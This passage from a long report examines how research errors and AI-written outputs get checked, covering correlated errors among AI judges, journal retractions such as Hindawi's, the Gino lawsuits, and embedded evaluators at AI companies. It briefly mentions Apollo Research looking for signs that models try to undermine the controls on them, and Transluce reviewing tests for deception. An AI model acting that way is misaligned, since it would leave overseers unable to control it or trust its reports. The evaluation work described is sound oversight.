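Other researchers have measured how strongly the errors of different models correlate, though mostly on short judging tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges to check labels for products in online shops. The correlation between their errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. By the formula above, two checkers that each miss 10% would together miss 5.8% if they came from the same family and 4.1% if they came from different families, compared with 1% if their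 errors were independent.

Large panels suffer from the same problem. With *n* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For the 21 judges, whose average correlation was 0.36, this gives the equivalent of about 2.6 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same sort could not raise that number above 1/0.36, or about 2.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those 51 might be mistakes in the answer key, which would make the judges' errors look more similar than they are. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and changing the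 model family, the style of prompt or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors.

The tests with planted errors suggest the same for scientific papers. Six models running in OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of Nguyen and colleagues' planted errors, while the best single model caught 71.6%. That is a useful gain, but if their misses had been independent, the six would have caught more than 99%. In Litvak's test, all 11 systems missed the same seven of 100 errors, although the chance of them all missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500 if their misses had been independent. Some errors are hard for everybody, including people, so shared training doesn't explain all of this overlap. Whatever the cause, several clean reports give an auditor much weaker evidence than they appear to.

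AI reviewers also make the same points as each other more often than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% of pairs from different human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that the human reviewers made.

Checkers that work in different ways provide the best evidence against pessimism. Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions were two of the best systems in the astrophysics test. Both used Claude Opus 4.7, although Skepthical also used other companies' models, yet their detections of citation and numerical errors were almost uncorrelated (about 0.04). This suggests that an auditor may gain more from adding a checker with a different method than from having another model read the same text. For example, one checker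 could read the report while another opens its sources or re-runs its calculations.

### Auditing the whole literature

In *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, Kaurov and Oreskes expect that AI systems will soon make a global audit of the scientific record possible, and predict that it will uncover some outright fraud and far more ordinary errors. They worry most about the public reaction. A government, a company or an anti-science group could run the audit and present routine mistakes as proof that science is broken, and people might believe them because an AI system seems impartial. Kaurov and Oreskes would rather have scientists run the audit themselves and explain beforehand what it is likely to find.

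The technical side of their prediction looks sound. By August 2026, Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reported that agents were proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and in reference databases. AI reviewers also find problems that people miss. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct.

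Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to a first pass. In early 2025, a check by the Black Spatula Project or YesNoError cost between 15 cents and a few dollars per paper. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, and Gemini 3 Flash found 36 of the 100 errors for less than half a cent per paper. Skepthical, which does much more work, cost $2.41. More expensive tools can be worth buying. The commercial service Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper and found fewer errors than GPT-5.5, but it added more errors to the combined total than any other system.

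Topaz's audit of biomedical references covered 2.5 million papers. Checking that many at 30 cents each would cost about $750,000 and, at the rate in Litvak's test, produce about 128 million comments. Reading them at one minute each would take more than two million hours. An audit on that scale would have to discard most minor comments automatically and send people only the few that could change a paper's conclusions.

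### Confirming a flag before naming anyone

Newman said in 2025 that finding experts to check the flags was the Black Spatula Project's greatest bottleneck. Better models have reduced the work per flag, and software can reduce it further by showing the evidence behind each one. *FactReview* (2026) presents a tool that runs a paper's code where it can and links each comment to its evidence. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers with the tool spent 74% less time and identified an average of 9.4 issues per paper, compared with 5.6 without it. The higher count may include some of the tool's mistakes that reviewers accepted.

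A wrong flag harms the person it names. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on papers by Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than any other researcher on its list. The chatbots wrongly classified almost 18% of his unretracted papers as retracted. Anyone can check a paper's status on the journal's website in a minute, and an auditor who skipped this step could have published a false accusation.

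Other flags need an expert, and sometimes more than one. When two of Kim and colleagues' scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed in 14% of cases about whether it was correct. For a serious flag, it makes sense for one specialist to repeat the calculation or open the source without first reading the model's explanation, and for a second to review the result. Someone should then ask the authors, who may have a file or a reason that the paper leaves out. Until these checks are complete, reviewers should send the flag privately to the authors, as the Black Spatula Project does, and not post it on a public website.

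## What journals and universities do with a report

Only the journal can correct or retract a paper, and usually only the authors' university can demand their notebooks. A checker who has confirmed a fabrication therefore depends on several other people to act on the report, and most of them have something to lose by doing so.

### From a comment to a decision

A concern usually reaches a journal through an email to the editor or a comment on PubPeer. According to STM, some publishers get an alert when someone comments on one of their papers. Others have looked into a comment only when somebody sent it to them. The editor or the publisher's integrity staff then decide whether the concern is credible. An editor who accepted the paper is in an awkward position, because a retraction would also show that the journal's review had failed.

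If the concern seems credible, the editor asks the authors for an explanation and often for the original data. The authors have the most to lose, and guilty ones gain time by not answering. Even honest authors may no longer have the files.

If there are signs of misconduct, the journal also contacts the authors' university. The university has to find out who did what and whether it was deliberate, which can take much longer than deciding whether the paper is reliable. The university may also be investigating someone who brings in grants and prestige, and a finding of misconduct can be expensive. Dana-Farber agreed to pay $15 million to settle the case over its scientists' papers.

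Journals have often waited for the university's verdict before retracting a paper. In 2025, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose publisher members run more than 14,500 journals, told editors not to wait once they are convinced that a paper is unreliable. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* describes the guidance, under which neither an unfinished inquiry nor silence from the authors should delay the retraction.

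An editor who isn't yet convinced can publish an expression of concern. COPE recommends one when a credible concern will take several months to resolve. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* also lists cases where the university declined to investigate evidence of misconduct. An expression of concern can be permanent, so readers may never learn whether the paper was sound.

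A journal may not act even after a university finds misconduct. Two institutions found the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini guilty of misconduct nearly a decade ago. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier to ‘soon investigate’ two Macchiarini papers* (2026) reports that Elsevier had not begun to investigate two related papers more than a year after two critics formally asked it to retract them.

Some journals let an outsider, who has no earlier decision to defend, make the case for retraction. *Ceramics International* retracted 56 papers in the first eight months of 2026, more than 50 of them at the request of an "impartial field expert", according to Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (2026).

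### How many findings lead to a retraction, and how fast

By March 2024, journals had retracted 34.1% of the 2,213 papers that Richardson and colleagues linked by shared images, leaving about 1,460 unretracted. More than 90% of the 2,213 were published in 2020 or earlier, although some of the PubPeer comments on them were probably recent.

Some of these papers may not deserve retraction. When two papers use the same picture for different experiments, at least one is wrong, but the other may be an honest paper that somebody copied from. Still, most of these papers appeared in batches with the same few publishers, so honest papers are unlikely to account for two-thirds of them.

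Journals respond very differently to reports. Some have retracted more than 10% of their papers on certain kinds of RNA that paper mills favour, while others have retracted almost none. A low retraction rate can mean that a journal published good papers or that it ignored complaints, and comparing retractions with PubPeer comments helps to distinguish the two. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) did this across journals and found many with few retractions for the number of comments, which suggests that some editors respond much less actively than others.

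A typical retraction comes about 2.4 years after publication, according to 文 (2026), in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, which relays a report in *Nature*. בליזובסקי (2026), in *האקדמיות בארה"ב*, puts the delay at about three years. Both figures include the time before anyone noticed a problem. Nobody has good data on how long journals take to retract a paper after a complaint, because they don't usually disclose when they received it.

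The journal retracted Ariely's deadlines paper about two months at most after his co-author requested it. Neither author opposed the retraction, so the journal had no dispute to settle. When authors do object, even publishing the notice can be slow. Andrew Grey, a sleuth at the University of Auckland, told Retraction Watch that this can take many months after a journal decides to retract.

### The Hindawi retractions

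Hindawi published about 250 journals and charged authors a fee for each article. The American publisher Wiley finished buying the company in January 2021 for about $300 million, according to *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, a fiercely critical blog post by jamesclaims. Hindawi relied heavily on special issues, collections of articles on one topic put together by a guest editor. EdCentral's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022) reports that one Hindawi journal, *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*, grew from about 200 papers a year to 2,429 in only part of 2022.

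By August 2022, PubPeer users had left more than 2,000 comments on Hindawi papers. Both companies had said they did not monitor the site but would investigate a comment if someone sent it to them.

Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) describes an investigation that began in April 2022, when a chief editor raised concerns about one special issue. Hindawi's staff noticed odd behaviour among the journal's reviewers, built software to compare reviewers across all its journals, and found the same people reviewing for other journals. Some reviews shared text, some had come back extremely quickly, and a few people had written a great many. In September 2022, Hindawi announced 511 retractions in 16 journals on the basis of the reviewers' conduct alone. Only the publisher could see the reviews, so no outside sleuth could have made this case.

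Sleuths found other signs in the papers Hindawi had published. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, used the papers' dates to show that in one special issue of 62 papers, authors sent in revisions an average of about 20 days after first submitting. That left hardly any time to find reviewers, wait for their reports and make changes. Nick Wise, a researcher at Cambridge, looked at email addresses and found that in a special issue of 62 papers, 51 gave a contact address at Ma'anshan University, where none of those authors worked. Many of the addresses were almost consecutive numbers.

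The blog post concludes that nobody at either company had checked these papers. That may be too strong, since Bishop and Wise already knew which journals to suspect. But a publisher can compare dates and email addresses automatically at very little cost.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Hindawi announces its first 511 retractions |
| March 2023 | The index Web of Science drops 19 Hindawi journals |
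| April 2023 | Wiley announces 1,200 more retractions |
| December 2023 | Retractions for the year pass 8,000, and Wiley decides to drop the Hindawi name |
| March 2024 | The total reaches 11,371 |
| May 2024 | Wiley announces the closure of 19 former Hindawi journals |
| April 2025 | The total is above 13,000 |

Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles, more than all publishers combined had retracted in any previous year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). *Hindawi期刊批量撤销论文分析*, a study of 11,371 retracted Hindawi papers, found that the journals accepted them an average of 46 days after submission and retracted them an average of 526 days after publication. The clean-up was incomplete. Two years after the scandal broke, the blog's author could still find nonsense papers by searching the archive for "bosom",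 a word that appears in tortured phrases.

Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023) reports that Wiley lost $9 million in one quarter when it paused special issues, and that its revenue from Hindawi for August to October 2023 was $18 million lower than a year before. Wiley expected to lose $35–40 million over the financial year, roughly an eighth of what it had paid for Hindawi. These losses were missed income rather than fines or compensation. Wiley attributed the $18 million decline partly to publishing less and partly to authors avoiding journals that had been dropped from the index. It closed four heavily compromised journals in 2023 but blamed the 19 later closures on other factors, such as low submissions, according to UKSG (2024).

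The bad papers brought in fees as long as nobody noticed them. A publisher that looks for such papers early gives up guaranteed income to avoid a loss that may never come.

### Bioengineered, five years on

Cleaning up a journal can take years, even when the editors notice the problem themselves. In 2021, the editors of *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal, began an investigation after a jump in submissions and several requests to change author lists. Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup* (2025) reports that the journal retracted 86 papers between January 2022 and May 2025.

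René Aquarius, who led the Imagetwin check of brain-injury studies, and other sleuths examined about 900 of the journal's articles. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a quarter had signs of duplicated or manipulated images. In July 2025, the publisher stopped taking new submissions to concentrate on the old ones, and it marked more than 1,000 articles as under investigation.

The journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026). That was more than it had retracted in the three-plus years ending in May 2025. Even at that rate, retracting 1,000 papers would take more than eight months, though the journal may clear some of them.

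Judging by its earlier notices, the journal can reach a decision without proving fraud. Twelve notices in one 2025 issue cited serious concerns about the data, and 11 of them added that the authors had not provided the original data when asked. A journal that treats missing data as sufficient grounds doesn't have to establish who fabricated which data. Marking papers as under investigation also warns readers long before the final decision.

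### Why removal from an index comes late

Paper mills lose customers when a major index drops a journal, so publishers have more reason to fear removal than any other sanction. Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, usually puts a journal on hold for about six weeks before deciding whether to remove it. It can extend the hold to let the publisher investigate, and expects the investigation to take no more than 12 months. A removed journal normally has to wait two years before it can reapply.

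This process can begin only after a journal has published enough bad papers for someone to notice. A long hold gives an honest publisher time to clean up, but a mill can use that time to publish more. Clarivate put Sage's *Journal of Intelligent and Fuzzy Systems* on hold soon after Sage acquired it in November 2023. The journal was still on hold in April 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *A new journal record*, and by then Sage had retracted 1,561 of its papers.

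The indexes also act against few journals. Web of Science and Scopus each remove about 100 a year, while Richardson and colleagues estimate that roughly ten times as many publish mill papers. Many of those journals may have published only one or two such papers, which would hardly justify removal. Clarivate can act faster, and in early 2023 it removed more than 50 journals at once, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Addressing Paper Mills and a Way Forward for Journal Security* (2023).

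Late removal can also punish a journal that is already cleaning up. Clarivate dropped *Bioengineered* in April 2025, after a year on hold, and would not say which of its 24 quality criteria the journal had failed. Aquarius, whose study had found hundreds of unmarked papers, called the decision strange and asked what the editors had missed. Publishers have less reason to start a clean-up if it brings the same penalty as doing nothing. Clarivate says it may shorten the two-year wait for publishers that investigate early and openly.

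Clarivate removed the Elsevier journal *Science of the Total Environment* from its index in November 2025, before most of the journal's retractions. The journal retracted 165 papers in 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026). The timing suggests that the removal prompted the journal to act, but an investigation may already have been under way.

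### The publishers' case for going slowly

STM's account of the publishers' side draws on interviews with 18 specialists at 13 organisations. They report that a clear case of plagiarism may take weeks, while one with several authors and disputed facts can take months or years. Legal and privacy rules limit what a publisher can disclose in the meantime, so outsiders can mistake an active investigation for neglect. Public accusations can also damage people who turn out to be innocent.

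Authors sometimes go to court over retractions. Retraction Watch's *Lawsuit fails to block retraction of paper claiming to link heart-related deaths to COVID-19 vaccines* covers a case the author's side lost, but a publisher has to pay lawyers even when it wins. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies*, a blog post from the publisher MDPI, acknowledges that publishers may deliberately avoid wording that could make them liable. The resulting retraction notices are sometimes too vague for a reader to tell fraud from an honest mistake.

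Reports can be mistaken or malicious, since anyone can send one, including a rival. AI checkers make this worse. If one flag in six is wrong, a person who forwards 600 unchecked flags gives editors about 100 false accusations to investigate. An editor can reasonably handle a single report that comes with evidence before such a batch.

Retracting many papers at once risks treating honest authors unfairly. Sage's notice for the last 678 papers from the *Journal of Intelligent and Fuzzy Systems* lists five warning signs and states that the investigation found "one or more" of them. One sign was a citation to an article since retracted for manipulation, which an honest author could have cited before anyone knew about the manipulation. Cengiz Kahraman of Istanbul Technical University, an author of 20 of the papers, told Retraction Watch that Sage had acted without evidence. His word doesn't prove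 that the papers were sound, but a notice that gave the reason for each retraction would let others judge. COPE now recommends that editors offer a new review when a paper's authors may have had no part in the fraud.

These are good reasons to take care over a final verdict, but much weaker reasons to leave readers without a warning, because a journal needs less proof to publish an expression of concern.

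### Deadlines that nobody enforces

In November 2026, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed a timetable. National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* sets out three targets, counted from when an editor learns of a concern:

- within 4 weeks, the editor has assessed it;
- within 12 weeks, the journal has published a final or interim notice, or is deciding what to do;
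- within 25 weeks, most cases are closed.

The Academies also want journals to disclose when they learned of a problem, so that outsiders can measure the delay. They want editors to judge a paper's reliability separately from the university's inquiry into who was to blame. Bishop, who served on the committee, argues that authors should not have to associate a retraction with misconduct. More authors might report their own mistakes if they didn't make that association.

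COPE has refused to set a time limit because cases vary so much, and asks only for notices "as soon as possible". The Academies' targets are more useful, since a complainant can at least point to a missed date, but they are recommendations, and a journal that ignores them faces no penalty. The research ethicist C. K. Gunsalus called the timetable sensible, but noted that some of the Academies' other advice repeats familiar norms that are hard to enforce.

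Better detection will do little to correct the scientific record as long as editors can ignore reports. Journals had left most of the papers with shared images in place, and had acted on very few of the papers with fabricated references in Topaz's audit. Many of those papers were recent, and some may only have needed a corrected citation. But a specific body should be required to respond to each finding by a set date, and at present no body has that duty for most findings.

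### What venues do with AI-generated submissions

Journals generally let authors use AI to improve grammar without disclosing it, but require them to disclose more substantial use and do not accept AI as an author. Kovac (2026) reports in *Fake papers, flawed research and AI* that AI-generated submissions are still increasing. Adrian Barnett, who worked on the BMJ study of mill papers, and a colleague used AI to write a paper in half an hour, and he thought it was good enough to publish.

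COPE's 2025 guidelines count undisclosed AI involvement as misrepresentation, which is grounds for retraction. To retract on those grounds, an editor needs evidence that the author concealed the use of AI. A confession or a leftover chatbot phrase may be enough, but a detector's score is weaker evidence. If the author disclosed the use of AI but the numbers are invented, the editor has to retract for unreliability, as with any other paper. The rule also relies on authors to be honest, and no author at the four supercomputing conferences admitted to using AI for citations.

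Conferences can act earlier. NeurIPS rejected suspected AI-written submissions to its position paper track before review, according to its June 2026 blog post. Rejecting a paper is much easier than retracting one because there is no published record to correct. The authors can also submit the same text elsewhere, and nobody learns how many of the rejected papers were sound.

Agents4Science invited AI-written papers rather than banning them, but the FabScore audit could not check most of the claims in the accepted papers. Requiring authors to supply working code and logs would help a checker more than banning AI-written prose, and the requirement would apply equally to work by people.

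Preprint servers do not review papers in depth, but they can remove them quickly. *36 Preprints Withdrawn* (Bik, 2026) describes an unknown author, Edward Mason, who posted 143 items on ResearchGate in 2026, most about PubPeer, Retraction Watch and sleuths' work. He also had 36 preprints on SSRN, 34 dated August. By 23 November, all 36 were labelled "withdrawn". Few journals act within three months. The case shows how one person can produce criticism faster than its targets can answer it, though neither the number of papers nor their withdrawal proves that AI wrote them.

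### Reports outside academia

A company or government department that publishes an AI-written report usually decides for itself whether to correct it, as the Deloitte cases in Australia and Canada showed.

Courts are the main exception, because a judge has to rule on the case and can penalise whoever filed a false citation.

A producer can also correct its own work quickly if it wants to. The National Academies planned to release their report on retractions on 19 November 2026 but stopped because some of its references were wrong. According to בליזובסקי, the magazine *Science* had found sources that looked fabricated. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) gives a milder account, in which the cited works were real and relevant but some authors' first names were incorrect. Both accounts could be true, since a real work under the wrong names can look invented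 at first.

The Academies had verified the citations earlier in the year, as their policy requires. They checked them all again and released the report on 24 November, five days late. They had a strong reason to hurry, because the report's main criticism was how slowly journals correct their errors. They also ran an AI detector on the main text and on the passages around the faulty references, and it flagged nothing. The result doesn't explain the wrong names, because a language model can fill in a reference list without changing the prose.

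## Who does the checking, and with what access

The magazine *Science* could question the National Academies' references because it had no stake in defending the report. Few checkers are in such a good position, because the people who can see the most evidence often work with or for the person under suspicion, and the most independent checkers usually have only the finished document.

### Four kinds of checker in science

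| | Independence | Access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid outsiders | High, although some are rivals of the person they accuse | The published paper and any data the authors have shared | None, apart from publicity |
| Insiders who report a colleague | Low, because the accused may control their jobs or references | Files, equipment and daily work in the laboratory | None, but they can hand over evidence |
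| Staff of journals and universities | Limited, because a finding also embarrasses their employer | Submissions and reviews at journals, notebooks and computers at universities | Journals can retract, and universities can dismiss |
| Government bodies | Usually no tie to the laboratory, though the same government may have funded it | Records they can legally demand | They can bar researchers from funding or recover money |

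The best-known government body is the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI). It covers research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. ORI normally leaves the investigation to the university and then reviews the result, so it depends heavily on what the university chose to look at. It usually announces no more than about a dozen findings of misconduct a year.

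Insiders can notice things that never reach the published paper. In 2011, three junior researchers told Tilburg University that Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist in their department, was inventing data. He had often given students and colleagues finished datasets that he said he had collected himself. Journals later retracted more than 50 of his papers, which many outsiders had read for years without objecting.

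There seems to be no complete count of who starts retraction cases, partly because many notices don't say who raised the concern. Counting the PubPeer comments that came before retractions wouldn't settle it, because a comment didn't necessarily cause the retraction. Bik's work alone has led to more than 1,100 retractions, by her own tally. Hindawi has retracted more than ten times as many papers, the first of them on the basis of reviewers' records that no outsider could see. But sleuths had found other signs of problems in Hindawi's journals, so neither outsiders nor the publisher can take all the credit.

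### What protects outside critics

A pseudonym protects a junior researcher from an accused professor who might later review their grant application. Pseudonymous critics also have some legal protection in the United States. When the cancer researcher Fazlul Sarkar sued anonymous PubPeer commenters, a Michigan appeals court ruled in 2016 that the site did not have to identify them. But readers can't tell whether a pseudonymous critic is a rival, so the evidence has to be convincing on its own.

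Critics who use their own names are legally safer if they publish their evidence. US law generally protects opinions when the speaker discloses the facts behind them. Without this protection, according to the ACLU's *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), people with more power could use defamation suits to silence their critics. So a critic who posts two matching images takes less legal risk than one who writes only that a professor cheats.

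None of this stops anyone from suing, and even a weak lawsuit costs money to defend.

### Francesca Gino against Harvard and Data Colada

The dispute began in 2021, when the Data Colada bloggers found evidence of fabricated data in four studies co-written by Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School. *Our (First?) Day In Court* (Leif, Joe and Uri, 2024) recounts that they reported the evidence to Harvard before publishing it. The university investigated for about 18 months, and its report, quoted in The Harvard Crimson, concluded that Gino had committed misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". The school put her on unpaid leave and took away her named professorship. Data Colada then published its findings.

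In August 2023, Gino sued Harvard, business school dean Srikant Datar and the three bloggers for $25 million. She has always denied the allegations. The Harvard Crimson's *Embattled by Data Fraud Allegations* describes her claim that the school had made a deal with Data Colada to investigate her under a new policy written only for her. Supporters raised more than $300,000 for the bloggers' legal defence.

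The judge, Myong Joun, dismissed the defamation and conspiracy claims in September 2024 (Poets&Quants, 2024). He treated the bloggers' conclusions as their interpretation of evidence they had disclosed. He also ruled that Gino is a public figure, who under US law can win a defamation case only by proving that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Little-known researchers usually don't have to prove this, so their critics have less protection.

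After the bloggers won, they asked Joun to make Gino pay their legal costs, but he refused. Poets&Quants (2025) reports that he considered her defamation claims weak but had seen no clear proof of bad faith. A critic without generous supporters could therefore win such a case and still face a ruinous bill.

Gino later dropped the bloggers from the suit and added claims of discrimination and retaliation against Harvard, which revoked her tenure in May 2025. In early November 2026, Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims, avoiding a trial. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that he found Harvard had substantial evidence when it punished her, and that only hearsay supported the alleged secret deal. Joun wrote that the timing of the new misconduct policy deserved scrutiny but didn't prove that Harvard had aimed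 the policy at her. He stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct.

Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, report that Gino asked the court in late November to revive one claim, for breach of contract. Her lawyers argue that Joun applied a standard that neither side had proposed and that undermines Harvard's own requirement of "clear and convincing evidence" for a misconduct finding. The court has not yet ruled on Harvard's counterclaim for defamation, in which Harvard alleges that she gave it a falsified dataset in her defence, or on its request for sanctions over alleged destruction of evidence.

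The dispute over that dataset shows how much more a university can see than an outside critic. Data Colada had worked from spreadsheets, while Harvard's forensic analyst had copies of Gino's work laptop from 2021 and 2024 and a log of its activity. According to Simonsohn, the analyst found the disputed file only in the later copy. The log indicated that someone had copied it from a USB drive in September 2023, replacing a file of the same name. Gino, who maintains that the file is genuine, said in an affidavit that she had found it among materials from her old office. Nobody could test either account from the published paper.

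Litigation also burdens people who accused nobody. Andy King, an academic who doesn't believe he has ever met Gino, had to give a deposition after a constable brought a subpoena to his door. He tells the story in *A new episode in the Francesca Gino case*, a 2026 post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science.

### What the accused are owed

An official finding of misconduct can be wrong even when an insider raised the concern and investigators had the notebooks. In 1986, a junior colleague questioned the data of the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, and in 1994 the US Office of Research Integrity found her guilty on 19 charges. An appeals board dismissed all 19 in 1996. A false accusation can damage someone's income and reputation long before anyone disproves it, and Imanishi-Kari waited ten years to clear her name.

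Gino's objections to Harvard's procedure deserve a hearing whatever happened to the data. Her lawyer told The Harvard Crimson that no co-author or research assistant whom Harvard interviewed believed she had altered data, and that the university's own forensic firm did not claim to have proved her guilt. Three of the four papers were also older than Harvard's usual six-year limit on allegations. According to Chavez and Devine Guzmán, the university accepted the allegations about them because Gino had cited the papers more recently. That is a generous reading of the rule. Time limits exist because the old files and other people's memories that an accused person may need to answer a charge disappear over time.

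People also dispute how much proof a university needs. According to Poets&Quants (2025), Datar told the faculty that the evidence more than met the "preponderance" standard, which requires that misconduct be more likely than not. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard. An accused researcher should know at the start which one applies.

Outside critics can reduce the risk of a false accusation by asking the authors for an explanation before publishing. Data Colada's policy is to seek feedback from authors whose work it discusses, though in its post about the disputed file it quoted Gino's affidavit instead. Critics can also limit their claims to what the evidence supports. The car insurance data, for example, pointed to fabrication but not to a culprit. Posting the data and calculations also helps the accused, because others can then look for an innocent explanation.

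When universities and journals clear someone, they should also announce the result as prominently as the accusation. They should not let the accuser judge the case.

### Who could check AI output

Five kinds of checker could audit an AI-written report, analysis or program. Each has access to different evidence and would prefer not to find certain problems.

| Checker | What it can see | What it would rather not find |
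|---|---|---|
| The developer of the AI system | The model and its known failures, but a customer's prompts and files only if the contract allows it | That its product often invents results |
| The organisation that uses the output | Prompts, sources, drafts and logs, if it kept them | That work it has sold, paid for or acted on is wrong |
| A hired auditor | Whatever the contract grants | A problem that could lose it the client |
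| A public body | Whatever the law lets it demand | A failure in its own work or in work its government bought |
| Outsiders with data and legal protection | The document, plus the data and logs released to them | That an accusation they have already made is false |

The organisation that uses the output usually has the best evidence, but also one of the strongest reasons to ignore it. Deloitte had the prompts and drafts for its Australian report, and its client had a list of broken links. The model's developer may know how often the model invents references in general, but can infer little from that about one report.

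A public body could do the checking, but only if it has legal authority over the document. The Canadian watchdog could not investigate Deloitte's report because it lacked that authority. A public body is also not a third party when its own department is the customer. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) covers health research that the US government funds, but there seems to be no equivalent office for AI-written consulting reports.

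Outsiders have the least to lose when an audit finds problems, but they can still be biased. They may want attention, dislike AI or work for a competitor, and once they have made a public accusation, they have little wish to find a mistake in it. A good arrangement would therefore let several unconnected outsiders examine the same evidence and let the producer reply.

### Auditors inside AI companies

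The most developed plans for third-party auditing in AI concern the companies that build the models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify the safety and security claims of companies with the most capable models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly judge a particular system.
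- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidence because they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, but it is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of such models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Auditors would get access to the model's internals, training records and staff. A few of them could read especially sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The proposal would also give legal "safe harbours" to people who audit in good faith and follow established practice. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so they stand to benefit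 from demand for this work.

The terms of access can vary widely. The nonprofit METR conducted its June 2026 evaluation of an OpenAI model under a confidentiality agreement, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published post (METR, 2026). Readers can't tell what, if anything, the approval process changed.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can draw public conclusions from material too sensitive for the company to publish. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require the removal of certain sensitive information.

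Such removals were extensive in a report three weeks later on how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent deletion, but outsiders still can't form their own view of the redacted evidence, much of which METR reported had more than one plausible interpretation.

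Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. The last point is the most serious, because an evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to be careful about criticising the company. A right to publish helps, but only a law or a binding contract could stop the company from ending access after an unfavourable report.

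On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols, including ones for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research and Transluce have narrow tasks. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo staff may publicly explain the limits of their access. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

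In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge but welcomes the choice of evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

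### From auditing companies to auditing outputs

All these arrangements examine companies and their models. An evaluator might establish that a model rarely deceives its users without learning whether a sales forecast it wrote for one company is correct. Even a complete AAL-4 audit of the developer would not settle that question, since an error in the forecast could come from the customer's bad data or a careless prompt.

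One of METR's earlier reviews was closer to an output audit. It assessed a section of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could therefore compare a written argument with evidence behind it, as an auditor of an AI-written report must.

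To check ordinary outputs, the same organisations would need several things they don't have:

- permission from the developer's customers, who own much of the relevant material;
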